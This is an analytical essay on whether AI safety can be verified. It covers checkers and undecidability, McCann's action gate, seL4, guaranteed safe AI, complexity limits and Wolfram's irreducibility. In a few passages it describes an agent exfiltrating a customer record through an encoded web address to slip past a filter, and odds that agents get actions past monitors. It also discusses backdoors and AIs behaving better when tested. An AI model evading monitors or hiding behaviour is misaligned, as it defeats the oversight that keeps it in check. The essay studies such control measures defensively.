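A program that does the opposite of what its checker predicts has to contain the checker, so in a finite world it doesn't fit on a machine much smaller than the checker's own. A large computer can therefore be right about every program on a small one, but a still larger computer has to check the large one, and Melo and colleagues point out that this process never ends. This is a problem for anyone who wants a guarantee for every computer, including the one that does the checking. For a single AI, one larger checker would be enough, or a method that avoids listing the states, like the deciders that settled the five-state busy beaver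 machines.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* uses a theorem from 1950 to argue against the finite-machine reply. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic (a standard formal language with words such as "all", "some" and "not") that hold in every finite structure. A structure is a collection of objects with relations between them, and it can represent the whole run of a computer.

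The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each cell of the tape. A logical statement can describe the grids that start correctly, follow the machine's rules and reach the halting state. Some finite grid satisfies this statement exactly when the machine halts. Each finite grid is easy to check, but there is no limit on their size. A program that could always tell whether some finite grid satisfies such a statement would solve the halting problem.

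The paper grants that exhaustive search can check any single finite system, but it replies to Melo and colleagues that an AI needs a guarantee for all finite hardware configurations, because it might turn itself into any of them. This argument holds for an AI whose memory can grow without limit. But if an AI rewrites itself within a fixed memory, all its versions are states of the same finite machine, so one check of that machine covers them all. The same is true for any upper bound on the hardware, even the number of atoms in the galaxy. A single proof can also cover a particular system at every size. For example, a program with no way of operating the safe cannot open it, however much memory it acquires.

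Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore rules out a general method for designs of unlimited size. The finite-machine reply still applies to any computer that people will actually build, but the problem is how much computation the checking would take.

### Checking requests instead of programs

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026), who works for the company Mashin, proposes to stop judging programs altogether. The paper distinguishes what a system can do from what its rules cover. In most AI systems, different people determine each, so some abilities fall under no rule.

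Suppose an AI agent can send emails, search a database and open web pages, and a filter checks its emails for confidential data. The agent can look up a customer's record, encode it in a web address, and open that address, which sends the data out without passing it through the filter. Adding a monitor helps less than one might expect. McCann calculates that if a monitor misses one action in a hundred at random, an agent that takes a hundred actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. An agent or attacker that looks for gaps in the monitoring would have a better chance.

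McCann's remedy is to separate computing from acting. The program can perform any calculation, but the language it runs in has no instructions that affect the outside world. To act, the program must send a request to a gate, which checks the request and either carries it out or rejects it. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to the gate, because the gate checks only a short piece of data, not the program that produced it.

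A follow-up paper, *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026), applies this to an agent that handles 200 refunds a day. Each request contains an action, a target, the details and the context. The gate allows the request, denies it or passes it to a person, and records the decision in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. McCann has proved in the proof checker Rocq (formerly Coq) that no action can bypass the gate and that the gate always reaches a decision. The gate has a negligible effect on speed. In *The Two Boundaries*, a typical action took 0.23 milliseconds with the gate and 0.24 without it.

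Proofs of this kind are valuable because they rule out even the routes that nobody thought of. They do not ensure that the gate makes good decisions, and McCann says that a system with a bad policy will carry it out faithfully. In the web address example, the gate now checks the address before the agent opens it, but it still has to determine whether a string of letters encodes a customer's record. It could block every web page once the agent has read a confidential record, which is safe and easy to check but makes the agent much less useful. McCann also says that existing systems would need rebuilding, because nobody can add the separation afterwards.

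### An operating system with a proof

A gate is only as reliable as the software it runs on. CSER cites the successes of formal verification as evidence that people can reason reliably about particular programs. The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and decides what each program may use, so it is a gate of McCann's kind.

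In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues described a proof that the C code of an operating system kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof has about 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about twenty, including the development of reusable tools. The proof covers every possible input and rules out whole classes of common faults in the C code, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that programs cannot read or change data without permission.

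Klein and colleagues also stated that their original proof assumed the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked correctly. The later proofs about reading data don't rule out an attacker learning secrets by measuring how long operations take. So even the best example guarantees only that a small program, written with the proof in mind, meets its specification on a machine that works as described.

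### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs about what an AI does to the world outside the computer. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The AI itself can remain a black box, because no output takes effect unless it passes the verifier's check.

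One proposed example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification would exclude sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. The world model would relate molecular structure to disease, and the verifier would confirm for each order that the risk stays below a set limit.

They argue that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models and generous safety margins rather than proofs, and they did not have to guard against a bridge that could search for mistakes in their calculations, as an AI might.

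Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would give. On the 0-to-10 scale for the verifier, improvised testing is at level 1, standard sets of tests are at level 2, and strong guarantees begin at level 8. World models range from a simulator that nobody can interpret, through models that experts have audited, to models proved to follow from the laws of physics. Engineers already build adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. For human behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to build a model that is both accurate and understandable.

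The critics focus on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must now show that the model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes another critic, who points to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain design errors, but no guarantee that the craft would land or that a transistor would not fail on the way.

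The defenders reply that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a proof may need only a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees, without giving the exact figure. In general, the model should include everything that can happen, even if it also includes things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people this way, by listing a range of possible behaviour and requiring the AI to be safe for all of it. The defenders add that a monitor can watch for events the model excludes and hand control to a simpler backup system when one occurs.

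This works as long as the cautious model still leaves the AI something it can do. If the model for a warehouse robot allows for people walking anywhere at any normal speed, a slow robot that stops when somebody comes near can still pass verification. A chatbot is harder to verify, because a model that allows for every possible reaction to a message includes a reader who reacts by hurting somebody, so the verifier could not clear any message. To clear some, the modellers have to exclude certain reactions, and the guarantee then depends on whether they excluded the right ones.

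Errors in the model also accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to 37% after a thousand steps. This is one reason to give guarantees for short periods and renew them, as both the proposal and the response recommend.

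Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models must be possible, because an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires a world predictable enough to model. But the verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, which is much harder than predicting the course of one, as an attacker must. They are more convincing when they say that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires writing them down where outsiders can challenge them.

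The more modest applications look the most promising. Dalrymple and colleagues mention computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and chips that work only in permitted places or that their owners can switch off remotely. Like seL4, these need only short specifications and a small model of the world.

### When AI writes the proofs

When seL4's developers finished their proof, the cost of labour alone was reason to doubt that anyone could do the same for large systems. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI systems on mathematics and a proof checker to do most of this work. One objection listed in the response is that AI would not help soon enough.

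Events in 2026 largely answered that objection as far as writing proofs is concerned. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May and that Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

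The 17-million-line proof is 85 times as long as the original proof for seL4. But length is a poor measure of difficulty, since a version posted five days later needed only 76,000 lines. It matters more for safety that the computer could check the longer proof, which no person could have read with care.

The result also means that the 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false will never halt. If halting would have made the machine open a vault, a gatekeeper who demands proofs would have had to reject it on 19 November and could have cleared it two days later. Making proofs easier to produce therefore reduces the number of safe programs that such a gatekeeper rejects, although by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no fixed set of sound rules will ever reduce it to zero.

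Proof will probably help most with ordinary software. An AI can write a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and users then have to trust the proof checker and the specification but not the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing old and vulnerable infrastructure software in this way. The same method could produce the gates and kernels that stand between an AI and the world. It helps less with the AI itself if the AI is a large trained network. Programmers design a kernel to work for reasons that a proof can follow, but training produces a network without any such design.

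De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people understanding, and that the AI proofs do not. This may be a serious loss for mathematics, but a gatekeeper needs to know only that a program is safe, not why. The gatekeeper must still understand what the proof establishes. Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it, so they could compare the Lean version with the original. Nobody has an agreed statement of "this AI will do no harm" to compare a formal version with.

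Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help write a specification by proposing candidates, criticising them, and looking for cases that one candidate allows and another forbids. People would still have to decide whether those cases should be allowed. Even "never open the safe" is incomplete, because a program could obey it and still send the bank clerk a convincing email asking for the contents. A rule against that has to mention the clerk, and proving that the program obeys the rule requires a model of how clerks respond to emails.

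## How much of the difficulty would faster computers remove?

Suppose everyone who checks AI systems gets computers a million times as fast as today's. A million is about twenty doublings, so this would take about forty years if computing power doubled every two years. The benefit would depend on how quickly the computation needed for a check grows with the size of the task.

### What a millionfold increase buys

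Faster computers help most with testing. Suppose a team tests an AI in n situations drawn at random from those it will meet, and it handles all of them safely. If the AI fails in a fraction p of all situations, the chance of n successes is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. After a thousand tests without a failure, that limit is about 3 in 1,000. A computer a million times as fast could run a billion tests in the same time, which would lower the limit to about 3 in a billion if the AI passed them all.

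However, this limit applies only to situations like those in the sample. If a bank tests its AI on a billion ordinary complaints, it learns little about complaints from someone trying to trick the AI, and the result means even less if the AI recognises tests and behaves better during them. Somebody also has to judge whether each response was safe. Faster computers don't speed up human judges or physical tests, such as sending a delivery robot on a ten-minute trip across town.

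To avoid relying on a sample, the team could try every possible input. A system with n on-off inputs has 2^n combinations. The new computer is a million times faster, and a million is about 2^20, so it can handle about 20 more on-off inputs in the same time. That is only two and a half characters of text at the usual eight bits per character. The 125-character message in Melo and colleagues' example has about 10^301 possible versions, and trying them all on the new computer would take as long as trying 10^295 on the old one.

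Faster computers would not make an undecidable question decidable. Searcher, the program that looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, could test a million times as many even numbers a day, but the gatekeeper would still have no method that answers the question for every program.

The table compares a computer that can afford a trillion steps with one that can afford a million trillion.

| How the cost grows | Example | Largest case with a trillion steps | Largest case after a millionfold increase |
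|---|---|---|---|
| n | Test n situations, at one step each | 1 trillion situations | 1 million trillion situations |
| n² | Compare every two entries in a log | About 1 million entries | About 1 billion entries |
| n³ | Compare every three entries in a log | About 10,000 entries | About 1 million entries |
| 2^n | Try every setting of n switches | 39 switches | 59 switches |
| n! | Try every order of n actions | 14 actions | 19 actions |
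| Without any limit | Decide for every program whether it halts | No general method | No general method |

Faster computers help a great deal with much of the routine work of control, such as scanning logs and filtering requests, because the time it takes grows like n or n². They help very little when a guarantee requires trying every combination. But the table describes methods, and a task may have a better method than the obvious one.

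### Twenty cities in under a second

According to a popular argument, ordinary computers face a fundamental limit that only a new kind of machine can overcome. The usual example is a travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Twenty cities have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so a computer that tries a billion orders a second takes about 77 years. A quantum computer could use a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996, which finds one item among N in about √N steps. At a billion steps a second, the search would take about two seconds.

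The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is wrong, because nobody has to try all the orders. A round trip is the same length whichever city it starts from and whichever direction it runs, so each route appears 40 times among the orders. Just skipping the duplicates cuts the 77 years to less than two.

An ordinary algorithm that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 does far better. Suppose the salesman has left home, visited Paris and Rome, and arrived in Vienna. The best way to finish the trip is the same whether he saw Paris or Rome first, so the algorithm keeps only the shorter route to Vienna. It does this for every set of cities and every possible last city, building up from small sets to large ones. For twenty cities this takes about 20² × 2^20 steps, or 420 million. A computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in less than half a second.

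The ordinary algorithm is therefore faster than the quantum search, and the gap grows with the number of cities. For 40 cities, a quantum search through all the orders would take almost 30 million years, while the Held-Karp algorithm would take about three weeks if the computer had enough memory.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has long argued that a quantum computer does not simply try all solutions at once and pick out the right one. In *The Limits of Quantum Computers* (Aaronson, 2008), he explains that one could factor large numbers quickly, but that there is reason to think it could not solve the hardest search problems efficiently. If an algorithm only tests candidates without using the problem's structure, the best a quantum computer can do is Grover's algorithm, which reduces the number of steps to about its square root. This would still double the number of on-off inputs a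 team could check, for example from 40 to 80, which is a bigger gain than the millionfold increase. For the 125-character message, it would leave about 10^150 steps.

Aaronson also gives an older example of a search that turned out to be unnecessary. The problem is to find agreeable spouses for a thousand people when each will marry only some of the others. In 1965 Jack Edmonds found a method that does this without going through all possible pairings, and the time it takes grows only as a fixed power of the number of people. The slowness of one method therefore doesn't show that a problem is hard in principle.

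Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, may be hard in a way that faster computers can't overcome. The time the Held-Karp algorithm takes grows exponentially with the number of cities, so a computer a million times as fast could handle only 38 cities in the time now needed for 20. Scientific American's *Traveling Salesman* explains that a method that is quick for every list of cities would also give an efficient way to solve any problem whose answers are easy to verify, which most mathematicians think is impossible. But it also describes computations that were closing in on the shortest route through one particular set of 100,000 points, arranged so that the route draws the Mona Lisa.

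Those computations begin by allowing impossible routes, on which half a salesman takes one road and half takes another. The shortest such route is easy to calculate, and no real route can be shorter, so its length is a lower limit. The mathematicians then add restrictions that raise this limit step by step. If they find a real route exactly as long as the limit, they have proved that it is the shortest and don't need to try the others.

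### Finding one harmful input

Checking a program can also require a search. Suppose a program always finishes quickly and reads n on-off inputs. The gatekeeper can translate it into a logical formula that is true for exactly those inputs on which the program opens the safe. Finding out whether any setting of a formula's variables makes it true is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT.

The gatekeeper can easily confirm that an input is harmful by running the program on it. Finding such an input may be hard, and proving that none exists may be equally hard. If P equals NP, both tasks can be done in time that grows only as a fixed power of the program's size. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

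A 2025 article in the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to prove that SAT requires exhaustive search, which would have settled the question. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025), two complexity theorists objected that the article made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for SAT. Computational Complexity (2025), the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reported that a known algorithm already takes less time than the article declared necessary. The authors replied that this algorithm needs an exponential amount of memory. Allender answered that it uses no more units of memory than it takes steps, and that it takes fewer steps than they had declared necessary. The popular argument about the salesman makes the same kind of unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for finding routes.

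Programs that solve SAT seldom try every setting of the variables. When a partial setting leads to a contradiction, they identify the choices that caused it and add a rule that excludes that combination from the rest of the search. This technique, conflict-driven clause learning, solves many very large formulas that come from real chips and software, but takes too long on some much smaller ones. Engineers who want a checkable system can therefore try a solver on their design and change the design if the solver takes too long.

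### Will it stop in time?

Nobody has proved that SAT takes exponential time, but mathematicians have proved that the bounded halting problem does. The problem is to determine whether a given program stops within T steps. A checker can always find out by running the program for T steps. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the time hierarchy theorem, by which computers with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no program can solve with less. The same reasoning shows that no checker can solve the bounded halting problem for every program and every T much faster than by running the program.

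*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* sketches the proof, which resembles the one for the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always determine within 900,000 steps whether a program stops within a million. Somebody could then write a program that makes the checker wrong by running it on the program's own text and doing the opposite of what it outputs. If the checker outputs "it stops in time", the program loops for another million steps. If the checker outputs "it does not", the program stops at once, after little more than 900,000 steps.

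The sketch ignores the extra time that simulation takes, as its author admits. A checker that runs another program usually needs several steps of its own for each step of that program, so the time that is always enough is longer than the time that the theorem proves insufficient. But the theorem doesn't depend on whether P equals NP or on any other open question.

Some checks are intractable because a few digits are enough to write an enormous deadline. The question "Does this program stop within 2^80 steps?" is short, but for some programs nobody can answer it with much less than 2^80 steps of work. Doubling the deadline doubles the work but makes the question only one binary digit longer.

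The value of a faster computer depends on who has it. If the gatekeeper's computer is a million times as fast as the AI's, it can run through a day of the AI's computation in about a tenth of a second, given the same inputs. This advantage disappears if the AI moves to an equally fast computer. Reserving the fastest computers for checking would therefore help the gatekeeper keep ahead of an arbitrary program, but a general increase in computing power would not.

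The theorem is about the worst case too, and many programs are easy to judge without running them. It does not cover weather forecasts, which fail mainly because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly.

The answer is less certain for systems with limited memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* describes checking a fixed finite system as PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding whether a program confined to a given amount of memory can ever open the safe. The paper calls the difficulty insurmountable, but nobody has proved that the time needed to solve these problems must grow explosively with their size. Most experts expect that it must, and they are even more confident of this than that P and NP differ.

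### *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, June 2025) applies this kind of theory directly to AI safety. Yao treats an AI as a function from inputs to outputs, some of which are harmful. The error rate is the fraction of inputs on which the AI does harm, and the checker must establish that this rate is below a required level. The AI is flexible enough to compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs. The paper formally defines m as the number of separate inputs, but its proofs work only if m is the number of on-off inputs, so m has that meaning here.

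Yao argues that because a more capable AI can do more damage, people will accept it only if its error rate is lower, and the acceptable rate approaches zero as capability grows. Yao takes this social claim from risk analysis, where people accept a deadlier accident only if it is correspondingly less likely. Yao's computational claim is that verifying such a low error rate becomes intractable, so people can't get this guarantee for the most capable AIs, where they need it most.

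To prove the second claim, Yao takes a logical formula with m variables and constructs an AI that does harm exactly when its inputs make the formula false. The AI is safe if the formula is true for every setting of the variables. Deciding whether it is true for every setting is coNP-complete, which means it is among the hardest questions where a single counterexample can confirm the answer "no". The proof is sound, and it shows that verification is intractable in the worst case if P differs from NP.

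However, the proof works only for tolerances below 1 in 2^m, where m is the number of on-off inputs the AI has, because the AI might do harm on just one of the 2^m combinations of those inputs. For any sufficiently complex system, the tolerances of aviation and medicine, such as Yao's example of one in a billion, therefore fall outside the range the proof shows to be intractable, not inside it as Yao argues. One in a billion is about 1 in 2^30, so the theorem covers this tolerance only if the AI has fewer than 30 on-off inputs, and a computer can try every combination for such a small system. For an AI that reads 125-character messages, the theorem applies only to tolerances below about 1 in 10^301.

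If one failure in a billion is tolerable, random tests are enough. By the 3/n rule, the team needs three billion tests without a failure, whatever the size of the AI. That takes five weeks at a thousand tests a second, and three seconds on computers a million times faster. An AI whose error rate is very close to the limit would still be hard to classify, but engineers can reject it.

Yao has a better argument for focusing on the worst case. A capable AI with misaligned aims would look for edge cases and exploit them, so its average error rate on random inputs would mean little. This is a serious objection to relying on the 3/n rule. But the AI would also have to search for a harmful input. If that search would take the checker too long, it would also take too long for an AI with similar methods and computing power, unless the AI or its maker already knows the input.

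Yao claims that no alignment technique that preserves an AI's capabilities can reliably remove a backdoor. In the proof, the AI does harm whenever a secret cryptographic function of its input gives the result 1. That happens for about half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it. A backdoor that opens for a single secret password would be a better example, since random tests would almost never hit on the password. A computer a million times faster could search for a password only about 20 bits longer in the same time.

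That proof also uses a faulty measure of how hard it is to verify an AI. Yao uses the size of the smallest circuit that correctly determines whether the AI is safe. But for one particular AI the answer is either yes or no, so a tiny circuit that always gives that answer is correct. The measure leaves out the work of finding the right answer.

Yao also tries to show that safe AI systems are extremely rare. If exactly one function of m on-off inputs is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 2^(2^m), or about 10^−308 when m is 10. But most tasks have many safe solutions, and rarity alone doesn't make a function hard to build, because nobody builds an AI by choosing a function at random. Phone calculators, for example, compute the one function that multiplies numbers correctly.

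Another theorem is that the safe settings of a neural network have "measure zero", meaning that a random choice would practically never hit one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe network unsafe. This is false for a network with some safety margin to spare, because by Yao's own account the margin changes only gradually. In Yao's experiment with simpler systems, 186 of 50,000 random ones (0.372%) met the safety threshold, whereas a set of measure zero should have produced none.

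According to Yao's remaining impossibility theorem, for any list of alignment techniques there is an AI that none of them makes safe. A technique that replaces every AI with one that does nothing is a counterexample, because it makes every AI safe, although it has no practical use.

The sound part of *The Alignment Trap* depends on the assumptions that the AI can be any function, that the guarantee must cover every input, and that P differs from NP. Yao concludes that developers must limit what AI can do, accept a risk that they can estimate only statistically, or find ways to make AI safe without verifying its behaviour. They can also combine these approaches, for example by putting a small verified gate around an AI that they have only tested.

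### Hardness conjectures in 2026

Yao's abstract states that verification "requires exponential time", which is a stronger claim than coNP-completeness. It would not follow from coNP-completeness even if P differed from NP, because a running time can grow faster than every fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential. To rule out such intermediate growth, computer scientists usually assumed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999.

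ETH concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm whose time grows like 1.618^n, where n is the number of variables, while exhaustive search takes 2^n steps. With this algorithm, a computer a million times faster can handle about 29 more variables in the same time, compared with 20 more for exhaustive search. Under ETH, such improvements would have a limit, because for some fixed number c above zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

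In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with a proof that its AI had found, and Anthropic published its own refutation. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, ignoring a factor polynomial in the formula's size. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so for any positive c, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps on large enough formulas.

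No computer will ever handle a formula large enough for OpenAI's algorithm to improve on exhaustive search. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, 2026). The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning in practice (*Another Step Towards Optiland*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

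The refutation removes the usual reason for thinking that checking a program must take exponential time, at least when the program translates into a formula not much larger than its number of inputs. A large neural network has far more connections than inputs, so its formula is much larger than that. For such systems, there may still be no method much faster than trying every combination of inputs.

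The case also shows how weak the evidence for a conjectured limit can be. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of a stronger version of ETH or of the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Ten years later, the first turned out to be false and the second true. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a two-year-old note on two other conjectures that AI has since refuted. One said that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The note gave only two reasons to believe it, which were that many people had failed to find a faster method and that the note's author thought it was true. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP either, but there is more reason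 to believe it, because a fast method for SAT would make thousands of apparently unrelated problems easy at once.

OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a computer-checked version. As Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is as hard as the hardest problems in NP to guarantee an approximate answer even slightly better than a standard method gives. For example, a security team may want to monitor as few computers as possible while having a monitored computer on at least one end of every connection in a network. A simple method is to pick a connection with no monitored computer at either end, monitor both ends, and repeat until every connection is covered. This never uses more than twice the minimum number of monitors. The new theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee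 at most 1.99 times the minimum for every network, unless P equals NP.

This is evidence that engineers cannot always avoid intractability by accepting an approximation. But this theorem, too, is about the worst case, and a particular network may be easy. The theorem does not affect the 3/n rule, because estimating a failure rate from random tests is not one of these hard problems.

In November 2026, Anthropic proved a limit that holds whether or not P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the result concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers. The permanent is the sum of the products from every way of picking one number from each row and column. As the table grows, any method that uses only addition and multiplication needs more steps to compute the permanent than any fixed power of the table's size. The theorem is the algebraic counterpart of the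 claim that P differs from NP, but it does not settle any question about checking programs, because computers can do more than add and multiply.

P versus NP remains open. When OpenAI released its October results, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought an answer closer, and a month later he still believed that an answer would take techniques AI would not find on its own. If P equals NP and somebody finds a practical method, a gatekeeper could take any program that runs quickly on inputs of fixed length and quickly find a harmful input or show that none exists. But the same method would break most of the cryptography that protects passwords and locks, including those that keep an AI within its bounds. It would not solve the halting problem or let a checker predict every program's behavior faster than by running the program.

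## Can a system be predicted or controlled without running it first?

The time hierarchy theorem rules out a checker that predicts every program much faster than by running it, but a particular program may still have a shortcut. For example, we can calculate where a clock's hands will be in a million minutes without watching it for that long. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most systems with complicated behaviour have no such shortcut. He calls these systems computationally irreducible.

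### Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite example is rule 30, a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton of this kind is a row of black and white cells that produces the next row by a fixed rule. In rule 30, each new cell depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the cell above or the one above and to the right is black, the new cell takes the opposite colour of the one above and to the left. If both are white, it copies the one above and to the left. Starting from a single black cell, with white cells on both sides, anyone can work out the first rows by hand:

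| Row | Cells | Middle cell |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | ■ | black |
| 1 | ■■■ | black |
| 2 | ■■□□■ | white |
| 3 | ■■□■■■■ | black |
| 4 | ■■□□■□□□■ | black |

The left side of Rule 30's growing triangle settles into stripes, but the middle column looks random. Of its first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column. One is whether anyone can find the column's nth cell in fewer than about n steps. Running the automaton to reach that cell takes about n² single-cell updates, or a billion billion for the billionth cell. All three were still open in October 2026, according to the hobby project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*.

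Other automata do have shortcuts. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of rule 158, whose even-numbered rows repeat the pattern ■■■□ and end with one more black cell. Anyone can therefore work out, without computing the earlier rows, that row one million is 500,000 copies of the pattern followed by a black cell.

Nobody has found a shortcut for rule 30, but this is weak evidence that none exists. Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, people assumed that computing a distant digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to compute binary digits without the earlier ones, although computing the nth digit still takes at least about n steps.

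### What has been proved about irreducibility

Any single row of rule 30 can be printed by a program that already contains it, without computing the earlier rows. A useful definition of irreducibility must therefore cover only programs that can produce any row on request. Zwirn and Delahaye call an automaton irreducible if every such program has to follow roughly the same path as the automaton. Before reaching row n, the program must produce some data for each earlier row in order, and a second program must be able to turn those data into that row in much less time than the automaton needs per row on average.

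They then prove that no program can beat direct simulation of an irreducible automaton by more than a constant factor. Suppose a program seems faster. Since it produces data for every earlier row, adding the second program lets it write out each row along the way with almost no extra computation. The combined program is a complete simulation, so it can't be faster than the best simulation.

The theorem doesn't show that any particular automaton is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye left that as an open problem and listed candidates, including rule 30 and rule 110. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row, but as of *Explaining Emergence* (2023) it had still not been proved irreducible. Another candidate, the powers of two written in decimal, looks doubtful because repeated squaring reaches large powers in far fewer steps than repeated doubling. For example, ten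 squarings lead from 2 to 2^1024 and skip almost all the powers in between.

Wolfram expects irreducibility nearly everywhere because of his Principle of Computational Equivalence. Under this principle, all processes above a very low threshold are equally sophisticated computations, so a brain or a computer has no advantage over rule 30 that would let it predict later steps without computing the earlier ones. Wolfram concedes in *A New Kind of Science: A 15-Year View* that the principle "might not be true".

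### Wolfram on AI

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applies computational irreducibility to the goal of an AI that never does anything bad. He argues that if the behaviour of the AI or its environment is irreducible, nobody can guarantee what will happen, because there will always be a "possibility of surprise". In his view, the only systematic way to avoid surprises is to build an AI that is not irreducible, but such an AI cannot use "the full power of computation".

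He also says that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that people can predict without running it. One of his examples is that the leftmost cell will always be black, which is easy to prove for rule 30. The new leftmost cell has a black cell above and to its right, so it takes the opposite colour of the white cell above and to its left. This holds for infinitely many rows, and would still hold even if somebody proved rule 30 irreducible. So it may still be possible to guarantee that an irreducible system will never do one particular thing, even though nobody can guarantee everything it will do.

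An unpredictable environment does not rule out guarantees either, since a thermostat needs no weather forecast.

We may also give up less by avoiding irreducibility than Wolfram suggests. By his own account, ChatGPT does almost exclusively "quite shallow" computation, because data pass through its network only once for each word or part of a word it produces. Human brains seem to specialise in shallow computation too. If so, a good deal of useful work does not need the full power of computation. This argument is weaker for an AI agent that writes and runs programs, because those programs can do computations as deep as any other program's.

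*Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment* quotes an interview in which Joe Walker asked whether irreducibility makes a mathematical definition of alignment impossible. Wolfram said yes, but his reason was that people don't want AIs to be like people as they are. That difficulty comes from what people want, and it would remain even if every AI were perfectly predictable.

### Seeing less and predicting more

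Physicists predict the pressure in a room without following its air molecules. The review *Prediction* (2010) estimates that an office contains about 10^25 of them, and each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether ignoring the details also makes cellular automata predictable.

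They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value and looked for a rule that governs the blocks. The rule is valid only if running the original automaton and then reducing the result to blocks gives exactly the same picture as reducing the first row to blocks and running the new rule.

Rule 146, for example, looks random in detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided it into blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black. Each round of the new rule covers three steps of the old one, and a black stretch loses one block at each end per round. A stretch of 100 blocks, or 300 cells, therefore disappears after 150 steps, regardless of the surrounding cells.

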